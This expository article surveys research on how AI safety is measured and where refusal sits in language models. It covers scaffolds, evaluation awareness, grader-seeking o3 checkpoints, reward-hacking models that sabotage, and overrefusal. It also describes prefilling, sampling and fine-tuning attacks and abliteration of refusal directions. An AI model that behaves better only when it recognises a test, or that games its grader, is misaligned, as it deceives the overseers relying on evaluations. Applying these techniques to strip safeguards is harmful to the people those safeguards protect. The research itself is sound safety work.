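| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, the models looked 5 to 20 points safer when they answered in their own words than in multiple choice. The ranking changed as well. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6), but Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.2 on open answers (75.0% against 60.0%).

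These gaps come partly from different scoring methods. For multiple choice, a program checks the model's chosen letter against a key. For open answers, a judge model grades whether the reply is acceptable, and it may accept a hedged reply that matches none of the options. In Zhang's experiment, changing only the judge's instructions moved harmful-response rates by 13.4 points on average, so a gap of five points could easily come from the judge. Gringras had a language model audit 30 of the open BBQ answers and found no sign that the judge had been lenient, but no human regraded them. Gringras therefore treats the gaps as differences between two whole procedures and draws no conclusion about the models' underlying safety.

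The open BBQ results also complicate the explanation of map-reduce. Open answers were nearly perfect, so losing the list of options doesn't seem to be enough to bring out bias. Yet in map-reduce, DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on questions without a clear answer rose from 2.7% to 28.9%. The increase may come from answering in fragments and then fitting them into a list, though Gringras's experiments can't separate the effects of these steps.

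### The same questions, opposite changes

The map-reduce scaffold had large effects on individual models that the average sycophancy score didn't show. The average rose by only 0.4 points, but the share of questions on which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's view fell from 49.0% to 32.2%. On the same questions, Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions for about half the items. It resisted the user only 18.7% of the time on those items, compared with 46.0% on the rest, which was close to its direct score. Llama 4 repeated such details for only about a quarter of the items. These results make sense if a worker that reads "the user is a lifelong conservative" tailors its answer to the user. But Gringras sorted the items by what the models had written, and the more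 political questions may be harder. A model's starting score also matters, since one that resists flattery 11% of the time has much more room to rise than to fall.

Wording alone can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Gringras sent 300 BBQ questions through chains of four calls and varied only how forcefully the instructions told the model to look for bias. The most forceful version lowered the BBQ scores of all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the loss came from questions where the passage contained the answer. On these, the share of "unknown" replies rose from 9.4% to 31.6%, as if the models treated naming anyone as biased. By contrast, forceful instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points.

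### What a reliability of 0.25 means

A buyer might hope that averaging several benchmarks would smooth all this out. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, estimates how far such an average would hold up if the evaluator had picked other benchmarks and other scaffolds. It splits the variation in scores into lasting differences between models and error, where "error" includes a model's tendency to do better on one benchmark or in one scaffold than in another. The coefficient G is the lasting share:

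G = V(models) / (V(models) + V(error))

Gringras estimates V(models) at about 0.00069 and G at 0.251, which implies a V(error) of about 0.0021. The square roots of these variances give a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for the models' lasting differences and about 4.5 points for the error that the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds to each model's average. Averages from four other benchmarks and four other scaffolds of the same kinds would be expected to correlate with these averages at only about 0.25.

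That estimate is very uncertain. Gringras had complete data for only five models, because a provider had used an older version of Gemini to answer the sycophancy questions. Resampling those five gives a 95% interval from 0, where the average would be useless for ranking models, to 0.879, where it would be very good. The estimate rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and it was 0.00 before Gringras removed some 2,700 unusable or mismatched records.

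So the result doesn't support approving or rejecting a model on this average. It also doesn't show that the average is unreliable, and it is even weaker evidence about whether models have general safety dispositions. G depends on how much models differ from one another, so five models with equally firm dispositions would produce a G near zero. The four benchmarks also measure different things, and most of the error comes from models doing well on one and poorly on another. Gringras projects that 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise G to 0.51, which is still weak for a release decision.

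Averages over scaffolds can mislead. In the same data, DeepSeek's TruthfulQA scores differed by 47.5 points between the best and worst of the four set-ups, even though the choice of scaffold accounts for only 0.5% of the overall variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

### Questionnaires that measure yes-saying

Multiple-choice tests have another weakness, which psychologists have known about for decades. Some people agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested whether language models do the same. They gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 post-trained models and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Their model of a single answer is

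x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where x is the answer and m is the midpoint of the scale. The trait is θ, and b is the response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item asks. The sign k is +1 for an item like "I worry about things", where agreement indicates neuroticism, and −1 for "I keep my cool", where agreement indicates the opposite. The last term, ε, is noise.

Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5, so m is 3. An unbiased anxious respondent might average 4 on the worry items and 2 on the calm ones, while a yes-sayer might average 4 on both. The trait estimate is the midpoint plus half the difference between the two averages. That gives 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 for the anxious respondent and 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3 for the yes-sayer, which shows no lean toward anxiety. The bias estimate is half the sum of the averages minus the midpoint, which is 0 for the anxious respondent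 and 1 for the yes-sayer. On a questionnaire with only worry items, both would score 4 and look equally anxious.

People who agreed more with the worry items agreed less with the calm ones (correlation −0.82), whereas models that agreed more with the worry items tended to agree more with the calm ones too (+0.68). In this framework, the share of variation between respondents that comes from bias is (1 + correlation)/2, or 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Across all five personality traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% between models. Leaving out the five models that gave the same answer to every item only lowers the range for models to about 78–87%.

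A questionnaire with every item keyed in the same direction hides the bias, because the bias makes the answers agree with one another. Meyer and colleagues added 24 risk-taking measures, some of them behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Across the 29 instruments, the models' answers were less consistent when an instrument had more reverse-keyed items (a correlation of −0.95), and consistency fell to around zero on balanced instruments. More capable models showed less bias but still had some. On a common scale, average bias was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for the ten proprietary models and 0.09 for the average person.

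The percentages describe differences between models. If post-training had given all 56 models much the same personality, the trait would vary little between them and bias would account for most of the remaining variation, even if each model's personality were perfectly stable. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. They studied personality and risk-taking, not refusal.

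Their logic does apply to safety tests, though. A benchmark of only harmful requests is keyed in one direction, and harmless requests serve as the reverse-keyed items. In Gringras's data, GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 57.1% of the harmless requests when asked directly and 37.1% in map-reduce. Scores on XSTest and OR-Bench rose by 8.4 points on average in map-reduce, an apparent improvement, but Llama 4's refusals of the harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. At least for Llama 4, part of the change was a lower general readiness to refuse.

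### Traits in agents' working habits

Models may be more consistent in how they act than in how they answer questionnaires. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of 27,803 records from 345,667 published records of agents working on tasks such as programming, research and customer dialogue. The sample covered 80 models and 50 harnesses (also called scaffolds). They computed 318 features from each record, of which 211 described the agent's actions, such as how often one kind of step followed another, and 107 described its choice of words.

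A feature had to pass three tests to count as a trait. Two random halves of a model's records on a task had to give similar averages (a reliability of at least 0.7). Differences between models had to hold across tasks, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. And the choice of model had to account for at least 10% of the feature's variation. Of the 318 features, 79 passed, and statistical analysis reduced them to six broader traits, including how much an agent plans and how talkative it is. These six traits were almost unrelated to the models' own answers to personality questionnaires. The average absolute correlation was 0.11, and agents that described themselves as extraverted were hardly more energetic at work.

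This is decent evidence that some dispositions of post-trained models carry over from one task to another, and it makes a general scepticism based on questionnaires hard to sustain. However, the bar was fairly low, because a correlation of 0.3 between tasks leaves plenty of room for a model to be careful in one job and careless in the next. Three quarters of the features still failed. Zhao and colleagues also subtracted one average effect for each harness, which can't correct for a harness that pushes two models in opposite directions, as map-reduce did with Opus and Llama. The traits also describe working style, such as thorough planning or a cheerful tone, which an agent can show while doing something dangerous.

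### Whether models recognise a test

A safety score could also be wrong because the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test. This ability to recognize tests, called evaluation awareness, is well documented. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use far better than chance. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites this result, along with work showing that simple classifiers can make the same distinction from a model's activations.

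Newer models show signs of evaluation awareness, or recognising that they are being tested, in their written reasoning. According to the news site Forkast, the testing group Apollo Research found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as one limit on what its alignment tests show about the model. Kaplan notes that, in one case, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

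The rate depends heavily on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), a study of how models respond to hints about what someone prefers, reports awareness below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. A figure like 41.1% therefore describes one model on one group's tests and shouldn't be read as the share of all safety tests that the model recognizes as tests.

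Recognising a test affects the score only if it changes what the model does. The most direct evidence comes from steering, which means strengthening or weakening a chosen pattern in the activations while the model runs. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic weakened patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. In a forum post, Ivanov quotes a similar result from an Anthropic system card for a later Claude model. Weakening one pattern led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior", while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. The random changes served as a control, since any interference with a network might make it behave worse.

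Other experiments edit a model's written reasoning. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed remarks about being tested, partly by prefilling the reasoning, and found that this had little effect on open-weight models' answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on FORTRESS, the paired set of harmful and harmless prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews both studies and calls the evidence mixed.

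Part of the disagreement may come from treating all test awareness as the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) separates cases where the model's reasoning treats a prompt as a test of ability from cases where it treats the prompt as a safety test. On FORTRESS, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of ability. Complying would pass a test of instruction-following, while refusing would pass a safety test, so the two effects could largely cancel out when averaged. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives examples in which steering a model toward test awareness turned a refusal into compliance, and others in which steering it away had the same effect.

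Reading a model's reasoning won't catch every case in which it recognises a test, either. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use Python type hints, a harmless coding habit, more often in tests than in real use. They resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The habit was still more common in tests, by 7.0 points in one model and 65.3 in another. Because the models were trained to behave this way, the result shows that a model can act on recognising a test without mentioning it, but not how often released models do so.

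Current frontier models often recognise tests, and this sometimes makes them look safer. Nobody has a correction that would turn a measured refusal rate into the rate in ordinary use, and a single correction probably doesn't exist, because the effect varies in size and even direction between models.

### Models that side with their grader

A model can behave well for the wrong reason even when it doesn't suspect a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether reinforcement learning teaches models to do what their grader rewards rather than what their developers want. The grader is the automated process that scores replies in training or testing. As long as it rewards the intended behaviour, a model that does whatever the grader rewards acts identically to one that shares the developers' aims, so an ordinary test can't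 distinguish them.

The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of one model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Fine-tuning alters the weights, but here its purpose was to plant a belief. Stating the belief in the prompt might have looked like a test, and GPT-5.5 did treat one such set-up as a test and acted accordingly.

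They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of training. An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. In a comparison of coding style, preferences attributed to parties other than the grader gained little influence over the same period, so the late checkpoint hadn't simply become more suggestible.

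These checkpoints came from a training run aimed at capability, with no safety training, and the figures don't describe a model that OpenAI released. But they show that a 91% rate of keeping promises can depend almost entirely on what the model expects its grader to reward. If that model took an honesty benchmark and expected honest answers to be rewarded, it would score well. Højmark and colleagues add that more safety training may not help, because such a model could learn what the grader rewards in each new setting and keep its underlying aim.

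### A fault in the test or a gap in the disposition

A lower score counts against a disposition only if the model understood the request, was scored by the same standard before and after the change, and still acted differently. The gaps between multiple-choice and open answers don't meet these conditions, because the scoring changed along with the format. Most of the map-reduce loss on BBQ and TruthfulQA doesn't meet them either, because the workers never saw the full question. These results are reasons to distrust a particular test, or to doubt that its score applies to a particular product. The findings of Meyer and colleagues likewise undermine personality questionnaires but don't show what the models are like.

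Opus's greater sycophancy in map-reduce is harder to explain as an artefact of the test, because the same program scored both sets of answers and the reducer received the whole question. Most likely, the model's resistance to sycophancy was real but depended on how prominently the user's opinions appeared. Llama 4's weaker refusals in map-reduce were also measured with a single judge and a single set of requests, and a drop of 11 points on 125 prompts is more than chance would usually produce. However, the scaffold may have removed context that made some requests recognisably harmful, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

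The strongest evidence against a general disposition comes from a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Kaplan summarises. Their model learned to cheat on its rewards in real coding environments and then behaved badly on six unrelated evaluations, including tests for sabotage. After further safety training with chat-style prompts, it looked aligned in chat evaluations but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. The scoring can't easily explain this difference, because the training fixed the behaviour in the kind of situation it covered but not in another. The safety training was shallow in the sense of being narrow, and a chat benchmark would have given the retrained model a good score.

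This result comes from one model that picked up its faults in an unusual way, so it doesn't show that every model's chat refusals fail to carry over to its work as an agent. But if a developer has done its safety training mostly in chat, a high refusal rate in chat is very weak evidence about what the model will do halfway through a long task with tools. Kaplan's experiments also found that switching off a fine-tuned model's reasoning exposed changes that its ordinary answers had concealed, so that is another setting to check.

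## Where refusal sits in the reply and in the network

Researchers who have a model's weights can directly check which words safety training changed in its replies and which parts of the network its refusals depend on.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The suspicion that post-training changes little is older than these experiments. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities as a base model, and that alignment, meaning post-training, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. *LIMA* tested this with just 1,000 training examples, which had varied prompts and replies in one consistent, helpful style.

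The hypothesis was hard to settle because it was loosely worded. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters used three seemingly unrelated arguments. Some stressed how few examples a base model needs, others how few parameters have to change, and others how much a user can get from a base model without further training. The paper offers a definition from algorithmic information theory, based on the length of the shortest program for a task.

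*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested the claim about abilities. It found that models kept improving on reasoning tasks as they trained on more examples, and that post-training could help them use new knowledge. It called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

That criticism doesn't apply much to refusal, because declining a request takes far less skill than solving a maths problem. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave base models only the part of post-training that it classes as superficial, roughly a restyling of their word choices. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the models still lagged behind fully post-trained ones on maths problems and TruthfulQA. The hypothesis may therefore be nearly right about refusal, even if it is wrong about post-training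 as a whole.

### Which words safety training changed

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B base models with the chat versions that Meta and Google had trained from them. They prompted the models with the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI and used GPT-4 to judge the replies.

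The chat models began most of their refusals with the same few phrases. Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. To find out how often these phrases alone would lead to a refusal, the researchers put them at the start of the base models' replies and let the models continue.

| Fixed opening | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
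|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When replies began with the longest refusal opening, base models with no safety training looked almost as safe as the chat models. They had presumably learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining seldom goes on to comply. So a developer could get a very high refusal rate from training that changed only the first few words of a reply.

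To check whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues measured how far the chat model's predictions had moved from the base model's at each position in a reply. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At position k, both models see the same request and the same earlier words, and each gives a probability to every possible next token v. If P is the chat model's probability and Q the base model's, then

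KL(k) = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v)/Q(v)),

summed over all tokens. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as the chat model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely.

Suppose there are only three possible first words. The base model gives 0.60 to "Sure", 0.10 to "I" (as in "I cannot") and 0.30 to anything else, while the chat model gives them 0.02, 0.95 and 0.03. The divergence is

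0.02 ln(0.02/0.60) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.03 ln(0.03/0.30) ≈ −0.07 + 2.14 − 0.07 = 2.00.

If both models are already ten words into a harmful answer, the base model might assign a probability of 0.70 to the next instruction, 0.25 to some filler and 0.05 to breaking off, while the chat model assigns 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The divergence is then about 0.02, a hundredth of its value at the first word. The chat model is twice as likely to break off, but it still continues nine times out of ten.

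Qi and colleagues had each pair of models predict, token by token, harmful answers written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In both families, the two models' predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later.

This can make a model look safer than it is, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If training cuts the first token's probability to nearly zero and leaves the rest alone, the harmful answer becomes very rare. But if something gets the model past that token, the rest of the answer is as likely as it was before the training.

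### What happens when the first words are fixed

Prefilling tests this directly. When Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of the completed replies were harmful, up from almost none. The share rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with 40.

An ordinary benchmark doesn't reveal this weakness, because the model writes its own opening and replies are usually sampled at standard settings. In the same study, varying the settings that control how randomly the model picks words produced harmful replies to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests, with no change to the requests. Qi and colleagues' explanation is that random sampling sometimes misses the usual refusal phrase, and the reply then continues from whatever opening was sampled instead.

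Most of the safety training's effect on this model is "a few tokens deep", but the prefilling figures suggest that perhaps not all of it is. The figures level off, and with 40 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled, about 43% of the completed replies were still not judged harmful. Some of these may have turned back toward refusal, and others may have been too vague or muddled for the judge to count as harmful.

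Fine-tuning that undid refusals also changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the reply. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's errors on the new examples were largest at the first few tokens, so those tokens had the most influence on the updates. This helps explain why so little training was enough.

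*EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, accepts the finding for the models that Qi and colleagues studied. It cautions that the finding doesn't show that every post-trained model is shallow in the same way, or explain every jailbreak.

### Why training might stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People who write example replies don't naturally write one that gives half a bomb recipe and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

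Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, look for the cause in the training process. Training adjusts the weights by following gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that would most reduce the model's error. Bach and colleagues argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients. An early token depends on a shorter stretch of earlier text, so its training signal is less diluted. It is also part of the context for more later predictions than a late token is, so the weights that affect it receive more corrections. On this account, training finishes changing the opening of the reply but leaves later positions only partly trained.

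Their measurements fit this account. For Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence between the chat and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 about 20 tokens later. They also counted "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. The most common were line breaks, brackets and other formatting. When they penalised such tokens at every step, the success rate of four-token prefills fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and results on most tests of general ability changed little.

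This is better evidence for the pattern than for the explanation. The penalty pushes the chat model away from the base model throughout the reply, so it would probably work whatever had made the two similar. The token counts are also a little suspect because they compare the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version. A larger problem is that the argument about gradients applies to any text a model learns token by token, including maths solutions, so it doesn't explain why refusal in particular should end up shallow.

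In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a reason, specific to refusals, why training mostly affects the first words. When a model learns by imitation, the push on each token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.10 as the first word, the push is 0.90. If it gives the right next word a probability of 0.90 once "I cannot" is in place, the push is 0.10. The base model can already finish a refusal, so training on the later words changes it very little.

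That agrees well with what happened when Qi and colleagues had base models continue a refusal. But Lyu and colleagues' theorem assumes that later probabilities come close to 1. When they measured the probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, these rose sharply after the first few words and then settled at around 0.5, which would leave a fairly strong training signal. The effect is probably real but weaker than in the theorem, and the lack of suitable examples may matter just as much.

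None of these causes makes a shallow result inevitable. Qi and colleagues produced larger divergence at later tokens by training on replies that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that a model trained to reason about safety diverged from its starting model throughout its replies to safety prompts, while changing little on general ones. However, divergence measures only the size of a change, so it can't show on its own whether the later words became safer.

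### A direction that controls refusal

A chat model that doesn't reason first has to decide whether to refuse by the time it writes its first word, so it makes sense to look for the decision in the activations just before the reply begins. At each layer, the network represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction that points from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one. They computed these directions at different layers and positions, then kept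 the one for each model that had the most effect on refusal and the fewest side effects.

Before any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. When the researchers suppressed the chosen direction, refusals dropped sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse even harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results show that the direction can switch refusal off and on, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation.

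A matching change to the weights removes refusal permanently, producing an abliterated model. Arditi and colleagues estimate that this costs under $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and school maths changed by at most 1.5 points. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers suggest that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics that models refuse.

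Suppressing the direction didn't always eliminate refusal. With the direction suppressed, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 4.4% when it had its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The Qwen models showed almost no such difference. Further analysis suggested that the content of the prompts didn't fully explain why the two model families differed, so the Llama-2 models may have had another way to refuse, by following instructions.

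*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that newer open models are not uniformly harder to alter in this way. It also found that one classifier rated 48% to 89% of the altered models' non-refusals as harmful, depending on the model.

Work on individual neurons and weights supports the same conclusion. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, who weakened models' safety behaviour by removing a small set of safety-critical components while keeping the models useful. Lee and colleagues trained a model to be less toxic, then found that rescaling a few of its weights brought the toxicity back. This suggests that training had left the model able to write toxic text but made it less likely to do so. Li and colleagues changed refusal by switching off selected neurons, though the effect on the models' general performance was unclear. A behaviour that depends on a few neurons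 is at least as localized as one that depends on a direction, because a direction can involve every neuron in a layer.

### One direction or several

The phrase "a single direction" was too strong. Arditi and colleagues had described their result as more of an existence proof than a careful search. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used optimisation to find several directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. It also found cones of up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts, and every mixture in these cones affects refusal.

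Two directions at right angles can still interact as a signal passes through the layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues applied a stricter test, in which suppressing one direction must not change the other's role in the network. Some pairs passed, which suggests that these models have more than one mechanism for refusing.

Suppressing an optimised direction also reduced truthfulness less, lowering Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 56.7, compared with 52.8 for the difference-of-averages direction. Part of the latter's loss in truthfulness therefore came from an imprecise intervention rather than from a close tie between refusing and telling the truth.

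Models also decline for reasons other than safety. They may lack information, the ability to do what the user wants, or a body to do it with. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0.

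Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones in roughly the same proportion, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Suppressing them revealed clearer differences. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 kinds of refusal reduced refusals broadly.

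The number of directions needed to suppress refusal also varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) suppressed one direction in each of three models. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in an OLMo model and from 100% to zero in a Qwen model, but only from 90% to 47.5% in a Llama model. On this evidence, refusal is still quite localized, since a handful of directions is a small share of the thousands available. But the effect of suppressing one direction has to be measured for each model.

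### Models that reason before they answer

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they reply, so the decision to refuse no longer has to come before the first word they generate. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied where four open reasoning models make this decision. They used 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, generated five pieces of reasoning for each, and sampled five answers from each piece. On some prompts a model complied after one piece of reasoning and refused after another, but its answers hardly varied once the reasoning was fixed, so the reasoning was helping to determine whether it refused.

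Whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied with such prompts often depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. For one request about identity theft, the researchers compared openings that meant almost the same thing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average compliance score over 15 continuations was 0.98 when the reasoning began as if the question were the model's own, and 0.00 when it began by noting that someone else was asking. The shallowness that Qi and colleagues found at the start of the reply seems to occur at the start of the reasoning instead.

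GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason explicitly about safety policies, reached its decisions more gradually than the DeepSeek model. The comparison covers only 32 prompts per model, chosen because the outcome depended on the reasoning. Another limitation is that the DeepSeek model had learned by imitating a larger model and had no documented safety training of its own. Still, the difference suggests that how a developer trains the reasoning affects how far into the text the refusal extends.

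Suppressing a refusal direction made all four reasoning models more compliant, but less reliably than it does in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. This is the best evidence so far that refusal can be harder to separate from a model's other abilities, though a cruder intervention could also cause such a drop.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the roles of activations and reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They started with 100 harmful requests that the model always refused.

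| Refusal signal in the activations | Written reasoning | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0% |
| Weakened | Original | 39% |
| Weakened | None | 70% |
| Weakened | Rewritten with the signal weakened | 94% |
| Unchanged | Rewritten with the signal weakened | 48% |

The model complied more often without its original reasoning, so that reasoning protected the refusal. The altered reasoning alone produced much of the effect, even after the activations returned to normal. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both the reasoning and the activations, and weakening one leaves the other partly in place. The model almost completely stopped refusing when both changed together. The experiment covers only one 8-billion-parameter model.

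### Whether a switch makes refusal shallow

A single direction that controls refusal can be the result of a long computation, so these findings don't establish that models have only a superficial grasp of what they refuse. Researchers have also found directions for a text's sentiment, topic and language, and finding a direction for French doesn't mean that a model's French is superficial. To show that refusal is unusually fragile, researchers would have to suppress other trained habits in the same way, such as replying in the user's language, and compare the damage.

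*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also gives direct evidence that refusing a request is separate from judging it harmful. Llama and Qwen models had apparently detected the harm in harmful requests that they wrongly answered. Their activations at the last token of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the whole prompt, just before the reply, they resembled those for requests the models accept.

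The researchers then added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the models' answer from "No" to "Certainly". The answer generally stayed "No" when they pushed along the refusal direction, even though the same push makes a model refuse harmless requests. Fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests left the internal signal of harmfulness largely unchanged.

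Later work supports the separation between harmfulness and refusal. *HARC* (2026) finds that their directions diverge in certain layers across five model families. In the OLMo, Qwen and Llama models described above, a probe (a simple classifier applied to the activations) identified harm with perfect accuracy before and after researchers suppressed the refusal direction. The perfect score probably means that the examples were easy to tell apart, so suppression may still have impaired finer judgement.

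A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model acts on it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after further training on harmless reasoning tasks, identified a request as harmful in their written reasoning, then generated justifications for complying and complied. Identifying harm in this way does not protect anyone who relies on the refusal rate, but it may still be useful to a developer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a detector from the internal harmfulness signal. On persuasive jailbreaks against a Qwen2 model, it classified 75% of prompts correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

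*EvalSafetyGap* interprets the localization results about right. They support the view that some refusal behaviour is modular, meaning that it depends on a separable part of the network. They don't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end, and the survey doesn't treat them as justifying a general division between deep and shallow alignment. It also limits each result to the model versions that researchers tested.

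A localized switch is therefore good evidence that someone with the weights can easily remove refusal, but little evidence of how broadly the model refuses while the switch is intact. If the switch responds to a general judgement of harm, the model could refuse on topics and in wordings that training never covered, as the disposition reading predicts. If it responds to a few familiar features of harmful prompts, that would fit the trained-response reading. Suppressing the switch would look the same on a benchmark in either case, so researchers need to find out what turns it on. Work on the separation of harm and refusal has only begun to do that.

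### Small open models, and mostly refusal

These experiments require access to activations or weights, so outside researchers run them on open models. Many of these models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, the largest in Arditi and colleagues' study has 72 billion, and several, including Llama-2, are years old. Yang and colleagues add that their experiment can't be run on proprietary models because companies don't show those models' unaltered reasoning. Current frontier models have had far more post-training, much of it aimed at reasoning. That may have spread refusal more widely through the network, as the results on reasoning models hint, but the published experiments can't confirm it.

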